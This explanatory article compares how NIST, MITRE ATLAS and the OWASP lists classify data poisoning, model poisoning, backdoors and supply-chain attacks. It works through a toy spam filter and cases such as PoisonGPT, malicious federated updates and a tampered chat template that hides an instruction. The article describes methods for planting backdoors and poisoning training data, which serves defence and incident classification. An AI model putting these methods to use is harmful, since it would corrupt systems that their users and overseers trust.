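The Impact column has a weaker match for a model that bad training data has ruined. The name Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) fits, but the definition refers to degrading a model with "adversarial data inputs" to reduce confidence in it over time, and MITRE uses similar wording elsewhere for inputs to a finished model. A narrow reading excludes the 2008 attack on spam filters, which worked through training, while a broader reading of "inputs" could include it. Two careful analysts could therefore code the final step of the same attack differently, so a team that compares incidents should agree on one reading beforehand.

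### Poisoning without a published dataset

Many poisoning attacks don't involve publishing a doctored dataset. In the toy attack on the filter that learned to block invoices, the attacker emailed 50 junk messages to the company and waited for staff to label them. Nobody published a dataset, so AML.T0115.000 does not apply. Writing the messages might count as Develop Capabilities (AML.T0017), a broad entry whose examples include building websites with adversarial information. AML.T0010.002 is doubtful because the company collected its own mail instead of relying on a supplier's dataset. AML.T0020 clearly applies because it covers manipulating data collection.

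ATLAS also lists Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) under AI Model Access. This entry covers attackers who can influence a model through the place where its data comes from, such as those who feed false sensor readings to an industrial attack detector.

An attacker with a stolen password can instead edit the training data directly. ATLAS covers this under Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), noting that such credentials may let the attacker change the files used to develop a model. The entry has the Enterprise label because stealing a password does not involve machine learning.

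All these routes lead to AML.T0020. Counting incidents under that identifier would show how many attacks involved poisoned training data, but an analyst would have to look at the entries before it to learn how the attackers got the data in.

### The July 2026 rewrite

MITRE substantially changed its treatment of poisoning in release 2026.07. The new text of AML.T0020 and all of AML.T0115 are dated July 31, 2026. No later ATLAS release had been found by the start of December 2026, although a monthly schedule would have produced four more.

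The older text of AML.T0020 is still available in MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, a page on the website of D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures. PromptRiskDB has a copy that also shows the earlier tactics and maturity grade. The two versions compare as follows:

| | Before the rewrite | Release 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Poison Training Data | Training Data Poisoning |
| What the attacker manipulates | Data or its labels | Samples, labels, annotations, feedback or data collection |
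| Main effect | A hidden vulnerability that a backdoor trigger activates | Targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, worse performance, or backdoors |
| Tactics | Persistence and Resource Development | Persistence |
| Maturity | Realized | Realized |

The old definition allowed for attacks with or without changed labels, but it described the result as a vulnerability that a trigger would activate later. Read literally, it left out the 2006 and 2008 attacks on worm detection and spam filters, which had no trigger. The new definition includes them and covers NIST's availability, targeted and backdoor classes.

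The new definition explicitly includes removing samples, which can be as effective as adding them. In the toy filter's original training data, the word "invoice" appears in 10 spam emails and 40 legitimate ones. If an attacker with access to the data deletes 35 of the legitimate emails, 10 of the remaining 15 are spam, or 67%, which is above the 50% at which the filter starts blocking. A search for suspicious messages would find nothing, because the attacker only deleted emails and added none.

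The mention of feedback is important for language models. The older wording could be read loosely to cover forged ratings as a kind of label, but the new text clearly covers them.

The change of tactics separates preparing poisoned data from its effect on the victim. AML.T0020 had been listed under both tactics for years. *Poison AI training data*, a page by the cloud security company Wiz that was last edited in January 2024, lists the same two. "AML.T0020" in a report could therefore mean either that an attacker had prepared poisoned data or that a victim's model had learned from it. The current entry covers the victim's model, and publishing poisoned data is a separate technique.

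That technique, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), brings together three entries that used to be separate:

| Earlier entry | Current entry | Current maturity |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0019, Publish Poisoned Datasets | AML.T0115.000, Datasets | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0058, Publish Poisoned Models | AML.T0115.001, Models | Realized |
| AML.T0104, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | AML.T0115.002, AI Agent Tools | Realized |

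MITRE's old entry *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covered new datasets and poisoned variants of open-source ones, and *Publish Poisoned Models* did the same for models. The entry for agent tools was the newest. A reference page titled *MITRE ATLAS* dates it to February 2026, though the page takes its version history from Vectra AI, a security vendor. According to PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, the dataset entry was already graded "demonstrated" and belonged to the Resource Development tactic, so the merger changed neither its grade nor its tactic.

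MITRE grades the merged technique "realized" overall, as it does the sub-techniques for models and agent tools, but it grades the sub-technique for datasets only "demonstrated". A chart that shows only parent techniques would therefore suggest that real attackers have published poisoned datasets, which MITRE's grade for datasets does not support.

"Poisoned" also has a broader meaning in AML.T0115 than in AML.T0020. A poisoned model can be one whose file runs malicious code when opened, and a poisoned agent tool can contain hidden instructions. Neither attack needs to involve training data. A count of data poisoning incidents should therefore include AML.T0115.000 but not the other two sub-techniques.

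The three earlier identifiers are absent from the July file, so software that looks them up there will find nothing. The change to AML.T0020 is harder to notice, because the identifier still works but its meaning is different. Old descriptions also remain in use alongside the new ones. Besides the D3FEND page, AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS*, a reference page archived for a 2026 study, still lists "Poison Training Data" and "Publish Poisoned Datasets". Even in the July file, the entry for AML.T0010.002 calls AML.T0020 by its former name. A report that cites AML.T0020 should state the ATLAS release, and a team that combines old and new reports should reread any old ones that filed AML.T0020 under Resource Development.

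### What the entries leave out

A technique's record in the MITRE data file contains a name, a description, dates, platform labels and a maturity grade. Some records also include references or a link to ATT&CK. There is no field for the share of the data the attacker poisoned, although that share can determine whether an attack works.

An attacker targeting the toy filter needs to add 31 junk emails containing "invoice" to raise the share of spam among emails that mention invoices above 50%. If the company had 100 times as much mail, with 1,000 spam emails among 5,000 that mention invoices, the attacker would need to add 3,001. The 50 junk emails of the original attack would raise the share only from 20% to 20.8%, and the filter would still accept invoices. ATLAS classifies both the successful attack and the failed one as AML.T0020.

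ATLAS records the attacker's knowledge only indirectly. It has entries for obtaining public datasets, collecting private ones and gaining full access to a model, so an analyst can record how an attacker learned about the target. However, AML.T0020 does not indicate how much of that knowledge the poisoning required. An attacker who solved a difficult optimisation problem with full knowledge of the training data gets the same entry as one who guessed. ATLAS does distinguish white-box from black-box methods under Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043), but that technique concerns inputs to an existing model.

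AML.T0020 also has no sub-techniques. Its description mentions altered labels, targeted errors, worse performance and backdoors, but an analyst cannot select any of these separately. A clean-label backdoor and label flipping therefore have the same ATLAS identifier, while NIST's index would put them under different entries. The technique has a single maturity grade, "realized", which does not show which of the listed effects a real attacker has achieved. It already had this grade when its definition centred on backdoors, and still has it now that the definition is much wider.

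Nor does the identifier show the stage of training, because the definition covers both a model's original training and its fine-tuning.

An analyst can add these details when describing each step, as MITRE's case studies describe the circumstances of an attack. For the doctored email collection, a useful description would include how many messages the spammer added, how large the collection was, who assigned the labels, and whether the company trained a new filter or fine-tuned an existing one.

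## How OWASP ranks poisoning among application risks

NIST and MITRE each have several entries for poisoning, but OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications has only one. It covers tampering with training data, tampering with the model itself and some unintended failures. OWASP also ranks the risk, unlike NIST and MITRE. Poisoning came third in the 2023 edition, fourth in 2025 and fifth in 2026.

### Three versions of the entry

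In 2023, OWASP listed poisoning as LLM03, Training Data Poisoning. *OWASP Top 10 Risks to Secure LLM Applications*, a web summary of version 1.1, describes the risk as tampered datasets that make a model less accurate, secure or ethical.

The next edition is dated 2025 but came out on November 18, 2024, according to the Korean translation by OWASP (2025). The entry became LLM04:2025, Data and Model Poisoning. Respan (2026), which sells testing tools for AI applications, says the title changed because poisoning was no longer confined to the training stage. But fine-tuning is a kind of training, so the clearer addition is that the title now includes models. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* warns that models from shared repositories may contain backdoors or malware.

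OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning as manipulating "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data" to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. Embedding converts text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings. Many retrieval systems index their documents this way. Promptfoo interprets the embedding stage as retrieval from external sources, but OWASP's 2025 definition does not mention retrieval.

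OWASP calls poisoning an integrity attack because it makes the model's predictions less accurate. NIST uses "integrity" more narrowly. The 2008 attack that made spam filters useless is an integrity attack by OWASP's reasoning, but an availability breakdown in NIST's taxonomy. Comparing reports therefore requires knowing which definition each one uses.

The entry kept its title in the 2026 edition and became LLM05:2026. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* quotes the entry's opening, which describes "a class of attacks and failures" in which an "adversary (or unsafe process)" manipulates data or model artifacts, such as the files that store a model's weights.

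The words "unsafe process" include accidents. If a badly designed program keeps adding mislabelled emails to a training set, the result can count as poisoning under LLM05:2026 even though nobody attacked the company.

The 2026 entry also covers more stages. Respan lists pre-training, fine-tuning, embedding creation, retrieval and model distribution. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, adds systems that keep learning from new content without checking it.

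Another addition is *fine-tuning subversion*, in which someone uses the tuning process to remove a model's safety behaviour or install a trigger. Suppose an intruder gains permission to run fine-tuning jobs on a company's chatbot and trains it on 100 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The company's own dataset is untouched, because the intruder supplied a new one. Respan reports that OWASP didn't make this a separate risk because thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain.

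HackerDNA warns that developers cannot patch a poisoned model like a software bug and have to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it. That is right when poisoning has changed the model's weights, but the OWASP entry also covers retrieval, where the company can delete a planted document. The right repair therefore depends on the stage at which the poisoning occurred, which the entry's identifier does not show.

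The 2026 edition dropped the links to other frameworks that used to follow each entry. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, the Japanese translation of the 2025 poisoning entry, still has its links, which include AML.T0018, an ATLAS technique for backdoored models. A single appendix now maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Vectra AI reports that the appendix matches poisoning to ATLAS only by tactic. This match is loose because a tactic such as Persistence contains both Training Data Poisoning and the entries for tampering with an agent's memory.

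### Causes, methods and effects in one entry

OWASP's entry mixes attackers' methods and the effects of attacks with missing safeguards and accidents. The 2025 text has five common examples and five attack scenarios:

| OWASP's example or scenario | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Attackers introduce harmful data during training, which biases the outputs | Method and effect |
| Attackers inject harmful content directly into the training process | Method |
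| Users unknowingly enter sensitive information that later appears in outputs | Accident and effect |
| The developer trains on unverified data | Missing safeguard |
| The system has no limits on which data it can take in | Missing safeguard |
| An attacker manipulates training data or uses prompt injection to spread misinformation | Method and effect |
| Toxic data gets past poor filtering and leads to harmful outputs | Missing safeguard and effect |
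| A competitor writes false documents for the model to train on | Method |
| An attacker exploits poor filtering to insert misleading data through prompt injection | Missing safeguard and method |
| An attacker plants a backdoor that could allow a login bypass, data theft or hidden commands | Method and effect |

For the first example, OWASP names two techniques. *Split-view poisoning* includes buying expired domains that a dataset lists. In *frontrunning poisoning*, the attacker edits a site that accepts public contributions just before someone takes a snapshot of it for a dataset. Both exploit the time between when people check content and when a developer collects it.

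The example about sensitive information is further from poisoning, because a customer who types an account number into a chatbot is not trying to change its behaviour. If the developer trains on the conversation and the model later repeats the number, the harm is a privacy leak. The two prompt injection scenarios are closer to poisoning, but only if the application saves the injected text and later learns from it or retrieves it.

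OWASP has practical reasons for grouping these attacks in one entry. Its list has ten places, and separate entries for availability poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoors and model poisoning would fill four of them. A developer new to the problem would also start in much the same way for each attack, by finding out where the data and the model came from and who can change them.

Suppose a company has replaced its word-counting spam filter with a language model fine-tuned on its own emails. A review of the training emails could find 50 messages planted by a spammer, or a batch that an employee accidentally mislabelled. Either could make the filter block invoices. The company benefits from finding both, but a framework limited to attacks has no category for the employee's mistake.

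The drawback appears when something has gone wrong. Imagine that the company records three incidents in one year, all tagged LLM05:2026:

- A spammer planted a backdoor in the training emails. The company has to find the doctored messages, retrain the model and work out how the spammer reached the data.
- A colleague imported emails with the labels swapped. The company has to correct the labels and retrain, but there is no attacker to look for.
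- An intruder overwrote the model file on a server. The training data is clean, so the company can restore a backup of the model and investigate the break-in.

A manager who counts tags will count the same problem three times. For the count to be useful, the company would have to record whether the act was deliberate, what changed and what the model then did.

A broad entry is also hard to test. Respan points out that testers who can only chat with an application cannot check it properly for poisoning, because they need to see the build pipeline, the model store and how data comes in. It recommends reporting the category as untested then. Otherwise, a clean result for "LLM05:2026" might mean only that no tester entered the trigger.

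### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

OWASP weighted the practitioners' vote at 75% and the incident records at 25% in the 2026 ranking. The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's co-founder, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read and sort the records, and that this was the first year with enough data to influence the decision.

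In general form, the score is:

> score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

Two risks can get the same score on very different evidence. Suppose first place on either measure earns 10 points, second place 9, and so on down to 1 for tenth place and 0 below that. A risk that is third in the vote but outside the top ten by incidents scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6. A risk that is sixth in the vote and second by incidents scores 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 9, which is also 6. Experts rank the first risk highly despite few recorded incidents, and they underrate the large amount of recorded harm from the second.

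OWASP's real scale must be different from this one. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would fall outside the top ten by incidents, so it would score 7.5 on this scale. A risk in second place on both measures would score 9 and rank above it. Sensitive Information Disclosure, where an application reveals confidential data, is probably close to that position, because Infosecurity Magazine reports that the vote and the incidents correspond closely for it, yet it finished second to prompt injection. Scores based on the number of votes could explain this, because they would reflect how far ahead prompt injection was.

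Voters ranked Misinformation, meaning wrong but believable output that someone or something acts on, near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents. It rose from ninth place in 2025 to seventh, which Respan attributes to the incident data. Respan says OWASP chose the weights so that one year of imperfect data could move an entry but not change the whole list.

The OWASP announcement and the summaries by Invicti, Respan and HackerDNA give no vote total or incident count for poisoning, and they do not compare the two measures for it. The main disagreements they report between the measures are on prompt injection and misinformation, and the main agreements are on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Poisoning's fifth place could therefore reflect moderate scores on both measures, or a strong vote offset by few recorded incidents.

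### Why poisoning fell from fourth to fifth

These are the positions, from Respan's comparison of the editions, of every risk that has been in the top five. Some names have changed, and the table uses the current ones:

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
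| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Poisoning fell from fourth in 2025 to fifth in 2026 only because Excessive Agency rose above it. Excessive Agency is the risk that a model with too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act will do damage when its output is wrong. Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and supply chain ranked above poisoning in both editions.

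Invicti attributes the rise of Excessive Agency to the spread of agents that can change files, send emails and call other services. Excessive Agency hardly applies to a team whose model can't do these things, so for that team poisoning still effectively ranks fourth.

The table does not show whether poisoning became more or less dangerous, because its score could have risen or fallen without changing its order among those other risks. A lower rank is also weak evidence of less danger. Improper Output Handling, the failure to check a model's output before another program uses it, fell five places. HackerDNA argues that the risk did not shrink but fell in the ranking because developers understand it well and know how to fix it. The poisoning entry also grew between the two editions, so its two ranks do not measure quite the same thing.

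A shortage of recorded incidents may have lowered poisoning's score, which was not possible before the 2026 edition. Public vulnerability databases are a poor source on poisoning because they mostly list flaws in named products, and a company that discovers doctored emails in its own training set may have no such flaw to report. Vectra AI searched several large surveys, including the SANS 2026 AI Survey and Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and found no figures on how often poisoning occurs. The 64-page *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, from the World Economic Forum and Accenture, does not contain the word "poison".

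Successful attacks, backdoors in particular, may also go unnoticed. Vectra AI describes an experiment in which models trained on a small amount of medical misinformation gave more harmful answers but matched clean models on standard benchmarks. Even when someone notices the harm, they may not find the cause. If a poisoned model gives a patient false advice and the hospital reports only the advice, a classifier could reasonably file the report under Misinformation.

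OWASP argues differently about prompt injection, where it reads a low count as a sign that defences are working. For poisoning, a low count could equally mean that nobody is detecting the attacks, and a team should relax only if its defences are working. Backdoors were just as hard to detect in 2025, so hidden attacks alone cannot explain the change since then. They could matter only because OWASP now uses incident data.

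### OWASP's separate list for machine learning

OWASP's LLM list does not cover a spam filter that counts words, but its Machine Learning Security Top 10 does. That list dates from 2023 and is still a draft, version 0.3, according to Vectra AI. Its data poisoning entry (ML02:2023) covers the attack with 50 junk emails about invoices, while a separate entry for model poisoning (ML10:2023) covers an intruder editing the filter's stored word counts.

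Vectra AI regards confusing data poisoning with model poisoning as a factual error. It gives the example of federated learning, where the difference affects the defence because the server never receives the devices' data and so cannot screen it. OWASP's LLM list puts the two under one title but does not claim that they are the same, which is reasonable for a list of ten broad risks.

The machine learning list also has an entry for transfer learning attacks (ML07:2023), which the 2025 LLM entry linked to. In these attacks, someone tampers with a model that the victim then obtains and trains further. The LLM list has no separate entry for these attacks, which could fall under either poisoning or supply chain.

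### How the AI Exchange divides poisoning

OWASP also hosts the AI Exchange, an online guide to AI security that is open to public contributions. Its *AI Security Overview* gives the number of authors as over 170 and describes the guide as constantly evolving, so it has no yearly editions. The guide groups threats by the stage at which they arise, and poisoning appears mainly in *Development-time threats*.

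There, *broad model poisoning* is the general term for changing a model's behaviour by manipulating what goes into its development. It has three types:

- **Data poisoning:** an attacker manipulates training data, or data that the system adds to a prompt for the model to use.
- **Development-environment model poisoning:** an attacker manipulates the weights, or the code, settings or software libraries that help to create the model.
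- **Supply-chain model poisoning:** the victim uses a trained model that an attacker manipulated before the victim obtained it.

OWASP therefore uses "model poisoning" in two senses. On the machine learning list, it is separate from data poisoning, but the AI Exchange's broad sense of the term includes data poisoning.

The AI Exchange also lists where an attacker can reach the data. They can change it in storage, on its way to storage or at a supplier, or feed it in through the live product. For example, someone might create fake accounts and post good reviews of a product so that a shop's system learns to recommend it. The guide classifies this attack under development, even though the system is already in use, because the reviews become training data.

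This approach helps a developer decide where to put checks. If the company separates its training environment from the rest of its systems, tests there can catch data poisoned earlier, at a supplier or during preparation. The approach fits less well for documents that a system retrieves and adds to a prompt, because the model reads them after development is over.

The AI Exchange sorts the effects of poisoning into only two categories. *Sabotage* causes unwanted results on ordinary inputs, and *targeted data poisoning* causes them on specific ones. Its example is an autonomous missile whose camera system learns from labelled pictures. An attacker adds pictures of houses labelled as fighter planes. A good set of test pictures may reveal the fault, because it will contain ordinary houses. If the attacker uses only houses with white crosses on their doors, the test set will probably contain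 no such houses, and the attacker can later paint a cross on a real door.

The AI Exchange treats "backdoor" as another name for targeted data poisoning. NIST distinguishes the two, and would call the white cross a trigger and the attack a backdoor. The AI Exchange's "sabotage" does not exactly match NIST's availability poisoning. It includes false facts planted online for a language model to learn, because ordinary questions elicit them. If the false facts concern one company and the model answers everything else correctly, the attack fits NIST's targeted class better.

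The two OWASP publications also differ on accidents. The AI Exchange treats false information that enters training data by accident as a real risk, but one outside security. The 2026 LLM entry covers such cases with the term "unsafe process". A colleague's mislabelled emails could therefore count as poisoning under the LLM entry but not under the AI Exchange.

### One event under three OWASP schemes

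The company with the spam filter built on a language model could classify the same events as follows:

| Event | LLM list, 2026 | Machine learning list, 2023 | AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spammer plants messages in the training emails | LLM05 | ML02 | Data poisoning |
| An intruder edits the weights on the company's server before release | LLM05 | ML10 | Development-environment model poisoning |
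| The company fine-tunes a downloaded model that contains a backdoor | LLM05 or LLM04 (Supply Chain) | ML07 | Supply-chain model poisoning |
| A colleague mislabels a batch of emails by mistake | LLM05 | No clear match | Outside the scope of security |

OWASP also publishes other lists, including a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers systems in which the model acts through tools. OWASP therefore has no single classification of poisoning, and a precise reference needs both the name of the list and the year. For example, LLM04 meant poisoning in the 2025 edition but means supply chain in the 2026 edition. A company that kept its old tags without the year would now misread its poisoning incidents as supply chain problems.

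## Where data poisoning ends and model poisoning, backdoors and supply-chain compromise begin

One attack can involve data poisoning, model poisoning, a backdoor and a supply-chain compromise at once. Suppose a spammer downloads an open language model and fine-tunes it on emails that contain a secret string and are labeled "legitimate". The spammer uploads the result to a model-sharing site, and a company builds its spam filter on it. The spammer has used doctored data, altered a model, planted a backdoor and reached the company through a supplier. The terms used in the incident report depend on the framework.

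### Data or model

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning by whether the attacker controls part of the training data or the model itself. A change in the model's weights can't separate the two, because every successful data poisoning attack also changes the weights. Under their rule, the spammer's doctored copy is model poisoning because the spammer ran the training. Slipping the same emails into the company's own training set would be data poisoning.

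NIST's wording refers to inserting or modifying examples, which, read literally, excludes attacks that only delete them. ATLAS includes deletion under Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020). NIST probably didn't intend this gap, since an attacker needs the same control of the data to delete examples as to change them.

Fine-tuning services are harder to classify. A customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of a model on them. Vassilev and colleagues list public fine-tuning interfaces under model control, although the customer handles only data. This makes sense if control means deciding what the model learns. Someone who supplies the whole dataset and starts the training run has far more power over the result than someone who adds 50 emails to a set of thousands. But there is no obvious share of the data at which data control becomes model control.

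ATLAS covers tampering with models under Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), which applies to a model file and anything bundled with it. The technique has four sub-techniques:

| Sub-technique | What the attacker changes | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | The weights | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001) | The network's layers, or the operations before and after them | Demonstrated |
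| Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002) | The file, so that it contains malicious code | Realized |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) | The templates and settings that assemble the model's input | Demonstrated |

MITRE's definition of Poison AI Model includes editing the weights directly, fine-tuning the model and training it on poisoned data. AML.T0020 also describes models that learn from poisoned data, so an analyst could classify such an attack under either technique or both.

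The overlap shrinks if the analyst asks who trained the model. AML.T0018.000 can be read as covering attackers who train the model themselves, which leaves AML.T0020 for attackers who corrupt the data and let the victim train on it. The maturity grades fit this reading. MITRE grades AML.T0020 "realized" but AML.T0018.000 only "demonstrated", and the two grades would probably match if every model that learned from poisoned data counted as a poisoned model. MITRE doesn't state this distinction, though, and it didn't change the wording of AML.T0018.000 when it rewrote AML.T0020 in July 2026. A team that uses both identifiers for one attack should count the attack once.

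OWASP puts data and model poisoning in one entry, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. The 2025 entry is titled Data and Model Poisoning but defines only data poisoning. OWASP adds that model files from shared repositories can carry risks "beyond data poisoning", such as malware in pickle files, a format that can run code when someone loads the model. The 2026 entry explicitly covers manipulation of both data and model artifacts.

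The three schemes classify malware in a model file differently. OWASP discusses it in its poisoning entry, while ATLAS gives it a separate sub-technique alongside Poison AI Model. In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues describe suppliers adding "malicious code" to a model as a form of model poisoning, but they don't say whether this means any harmful code or only code that changes the model's outputs.

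### Backdoors as a class, a result and a step

In NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.), backdoor poisoning is a separate class defined by its result. It includes backdoors made with doctored data, malicious updates or changes to the network's structure, but only those made with doctored data are data poisoning in the strict sense.

OWASP treats a backdoor as a possible consequence of poisoning, which "may allow" an attacker to create one. This is closer to how the attacks work, because poisoning can ruin a spam filter without creating a backdoor, and attackers can create backdoors by means other than data poisoning.

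ATLAS separates planting a backdoor from using it. AML.T0020 or AML.T0018 covers the planting, and Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) covers adding the trigger to an input later. This is useful because months can pass between the two. If the company finds the spammer's string in its training emails before any spam containing it arrives, the report should include the planting but not AML.T0043.004. The company can also stop the attack at either stage, by cleaning the training data or by blocking emails that contain the string.

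However, MITRE labels AML.T0043.004 for predictive AI only, although language models can also have backdoors. NIST's taxonomy describes one, a poisoned phrase that works as a universal jailbreak. An analyst who filters ATLAS for generative AI would find the technique for planting the backdoor (AML.T0020) but miss the one for triggering it. LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) is a poor substitute, because a meaningless trigger string contains no instruction and would have no special effect on a clean model. It is better to use AML.T0043.004 anyway and note the mismatch.

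Hidden behaviour can be triggered without any action by the attacker at the time. MITRE's definition of AML.T0018 includes behaviour that depends on the context or conditions of deployment. For example, a coding assistant might write insecure code only for projects that mention a certain company, and the company's own programmers would trigger this during their normal work. AML.T0043.004 would not apply, since the attacker inserts no trigger. NIST's account of backdoors doesn't fit well either, because it requires the attacker to control the inputs to the finished model.

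Examining a model may not show whether it has a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite Khaddaj and colleagues' result that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without some assumption about the attack. Suppose every legitimate email from one bank ends with the same reference code. The spam filter may learn to trust any email with that code, and a spammer who noticed could exploit it as easily as a planted string. Nobody planted the bank's code, but the analyst needs evidence from outside the model to establish that.

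### The supply chain as a class, a route and a risk

NIST treats supply-chain attacks as a class, which in its section on generative AI includes both data poisoning and model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI systems depend on other people's software, as other systems do, and also on things such as outside data, ratings, models and plugins. They limit their coverage to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Stealing a password from a software supplier is a supply-chain problem, but it falls within this taxonomy only if the thief uses the password for something like poisoning.

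ATLAS treats the supply chain as one route to data poisoning. According to MITRE's text for AML.T0020, an attacker can gain access to the training pipeline and change the data there, or a poisoned dataset can come in through AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010). An analyst can therefore record both the supply-chain compromise and the poisoning.

OWASP ranks the supply chain as a separate risk, LLM04:2026, one place above poisoning. The previous edition's entry, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, covered third-party models and data that someone has tampered with or poisoned, and OWASP acknowledged there that its poisoning entry discusses some of the same risks. SC Media, a security news outlet, also mentions insecure infrastructure and unclear licensing terms in its guide to the supply-chain risk, though licensing problems can harm a company without any attack. Some incidents fit both entries, so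 the order of the two on the 2026 list may depend partly on where OWASP's classifiers filed those incidents.

OWASP also warns about low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. The developer leaves a large table of weights, W, as it is and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

> adjusted weights = W + B × A

A 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights, W, holds a million numbers. Two smaller tables, B (1,000 by 4) and A (4 by 1,000), hold 8,000 numbers between them, but their product can adjust all million weights. Developers share such pairs as small files called adapters. A company could check its main model carefully and still acquire a backdoor from an adapter less than 1% of its size.

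A poisoned adapter fits fairly easily into all three schemes. NIST's taxonomy, which includes components from suppliers, classifies it as supply-chain model poisoning. ATLAS covers the altered weights under AML.T0018.000 and the way the adapter reached the system under the model sub-technique of AML.T0010. The adapter can go under either LLM04 or LLM05 in OWASP's list, so a team that counts incidents has to pick one or record both.

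### Three cases that test the rules

These are the closest matches for three attacks that don't involve an ordinary poisoned dataset:

| Case | NIST, 2025 | ATLAS, 2026.07 | OWASP LLM list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, a published model with edited weights | Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) | AML.T0018.000 and AML.T0115.001 | LLM05 or LLM04 |
| Malicious updates in federated learning | Model poisoning (.011 or .026, depending on the goal) | AML.T0018.000 | LLM05, if the model is a language model |
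| A tampered chat template in a downloaded model file | No clear match | AML.T0018.003, plus AML.T0010 for the route | LLM04, and LLM05 on a broad reading |

### PoisonGPT

Mithril Security altered the open language model GPT-J and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company wanted to show that a doctored model could spread false news. SC Media reports that the altered model passed benchmarks.

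The company edited the weights directly and used no poisoned data, so inspecting a dataset could not have revealed the change. Like targeted poisoning, a narrow edit barely changes overall accuracy, so it is unsurprising that the model passed benchmarks.

PoisonGPT clearly fits Vassilev and colleagues' description of model poisoning as an attempt to modify a trained model directly. It fits their general definition of poisoning less well, because that definition requires an attack during training, and GPT-J was already trained. The two definitions are consistent only if everything before deployment counts as the training stage. Similarly, OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry lists PoisonGPT among its references, but its definition of data poisoning doesn't cover the case.

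PoisonGPT is easiest to classify in ATLAS, where AML.T0018.000 covers direct changes to the weights and AML.T0115.001 covers publishing the result. AML.T0020 doesn't apply. The supply-chain entry applies only once a victim has obtained the model.

A digital signature would help against this attack. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying the signature whenever someone uploads the model to a hub, selects it for an application or uses it in another training run. A doctored copy of GPT-J would fail a check against the original developer's signature. But Mithril could have signed its own upload, so users also have to check whose signature it is.

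### Malicious updates in federated learning

In the earlier federated learning example, an attacker on one of ten devices raised the average update from 0 to 1 by sending 10. Suppose the attacker had instead mislabelled the device's data and left its software alone. Normal training on that data might produce an update of 1, which would raise the average by only 0.1.

Under NIST's rule, mislabelling the device's data is data poisoning, and writing a false update is model poisoning. The difference matters because the attacker can make a false update as large as they like, while mislabelled data can only have the effect that training on it produces. In ATLAS, the mislabelled data is AML.T0020, and the false update fits AML.T0018.000, which covers interference with the training process.

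The server can't always identify the attack, because an update of 1 could come from mislabelled data, a cautious forger or an honest user with unusual habits. Its defences are therefore much the same in each case. For example, it could take the median (the middle value) of the updates instead of the average, so nine updates of 0 and one of 10 would give 0.

Vassilev and colleagues describe many rules of this kind, which try to exclude malicious updates, but warn that a motivated attacker can get past them by building extra constraints into the attack. If honest updates range from -1 to 1, for example, an attacker who always sends 0.9 will look normal and can still push the weight upwards over many rounds. Limiting the size of each update and adding random noise for privacy both help somewhat, but they usually make the model less accurate.

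OWASP's publications describe federated learning differently. The 2025 poisoning entry recommends it as a way to reduce the impact of altered data. *3. Development-time threats*, part of OWASP's AI Exchange, says that collaboration across trust boundaries, including federated learning and the merging of adapters, can reduce some risks by spreading out the training data but gives attackers more places to attack. The second view is more useful because federated learning also makes false updates possible.

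The supply-chain label would be too broad if it covered the participants just because they supply updates, or a chatbot's users just because it learns from their conversations.

### A tampered chat template

The language model behind a chatbot receives one continuous text. A *chat template* assembles that text from the developer's instructions, the user's message and earlier replies, and marks where each part begins. Some file formats, such as GGUF, can package the template with the weights, so a developer who downloads the model gets both.

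Suppose an attacker takes a clean model and changes only the template. Whenever an email contains the word "invoice", the new template adds a hidden instruction to classify the email as legitimate. The attacker publishes the file, and a company uses it for its spam filter. The filter works normally on other mail but accepts any spam that mentions an invoice. The training data is clean and the weights are unchanged.

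MITRE added AML.T0018.003 for such attacks on July 31, 2026, with the grade "demonstrated" and labels for generative and agentic AI. The entry also covers changes to built-in system instructions, the settings for splitting text into tokens and the format in which a model calls tools. An attacker could use these changes to alter which instructions take priority or to redirect an agent's tools. The attack works only if the victim's software uses the bundled template, because a program that uses its own won't pass on the hidden instruction.

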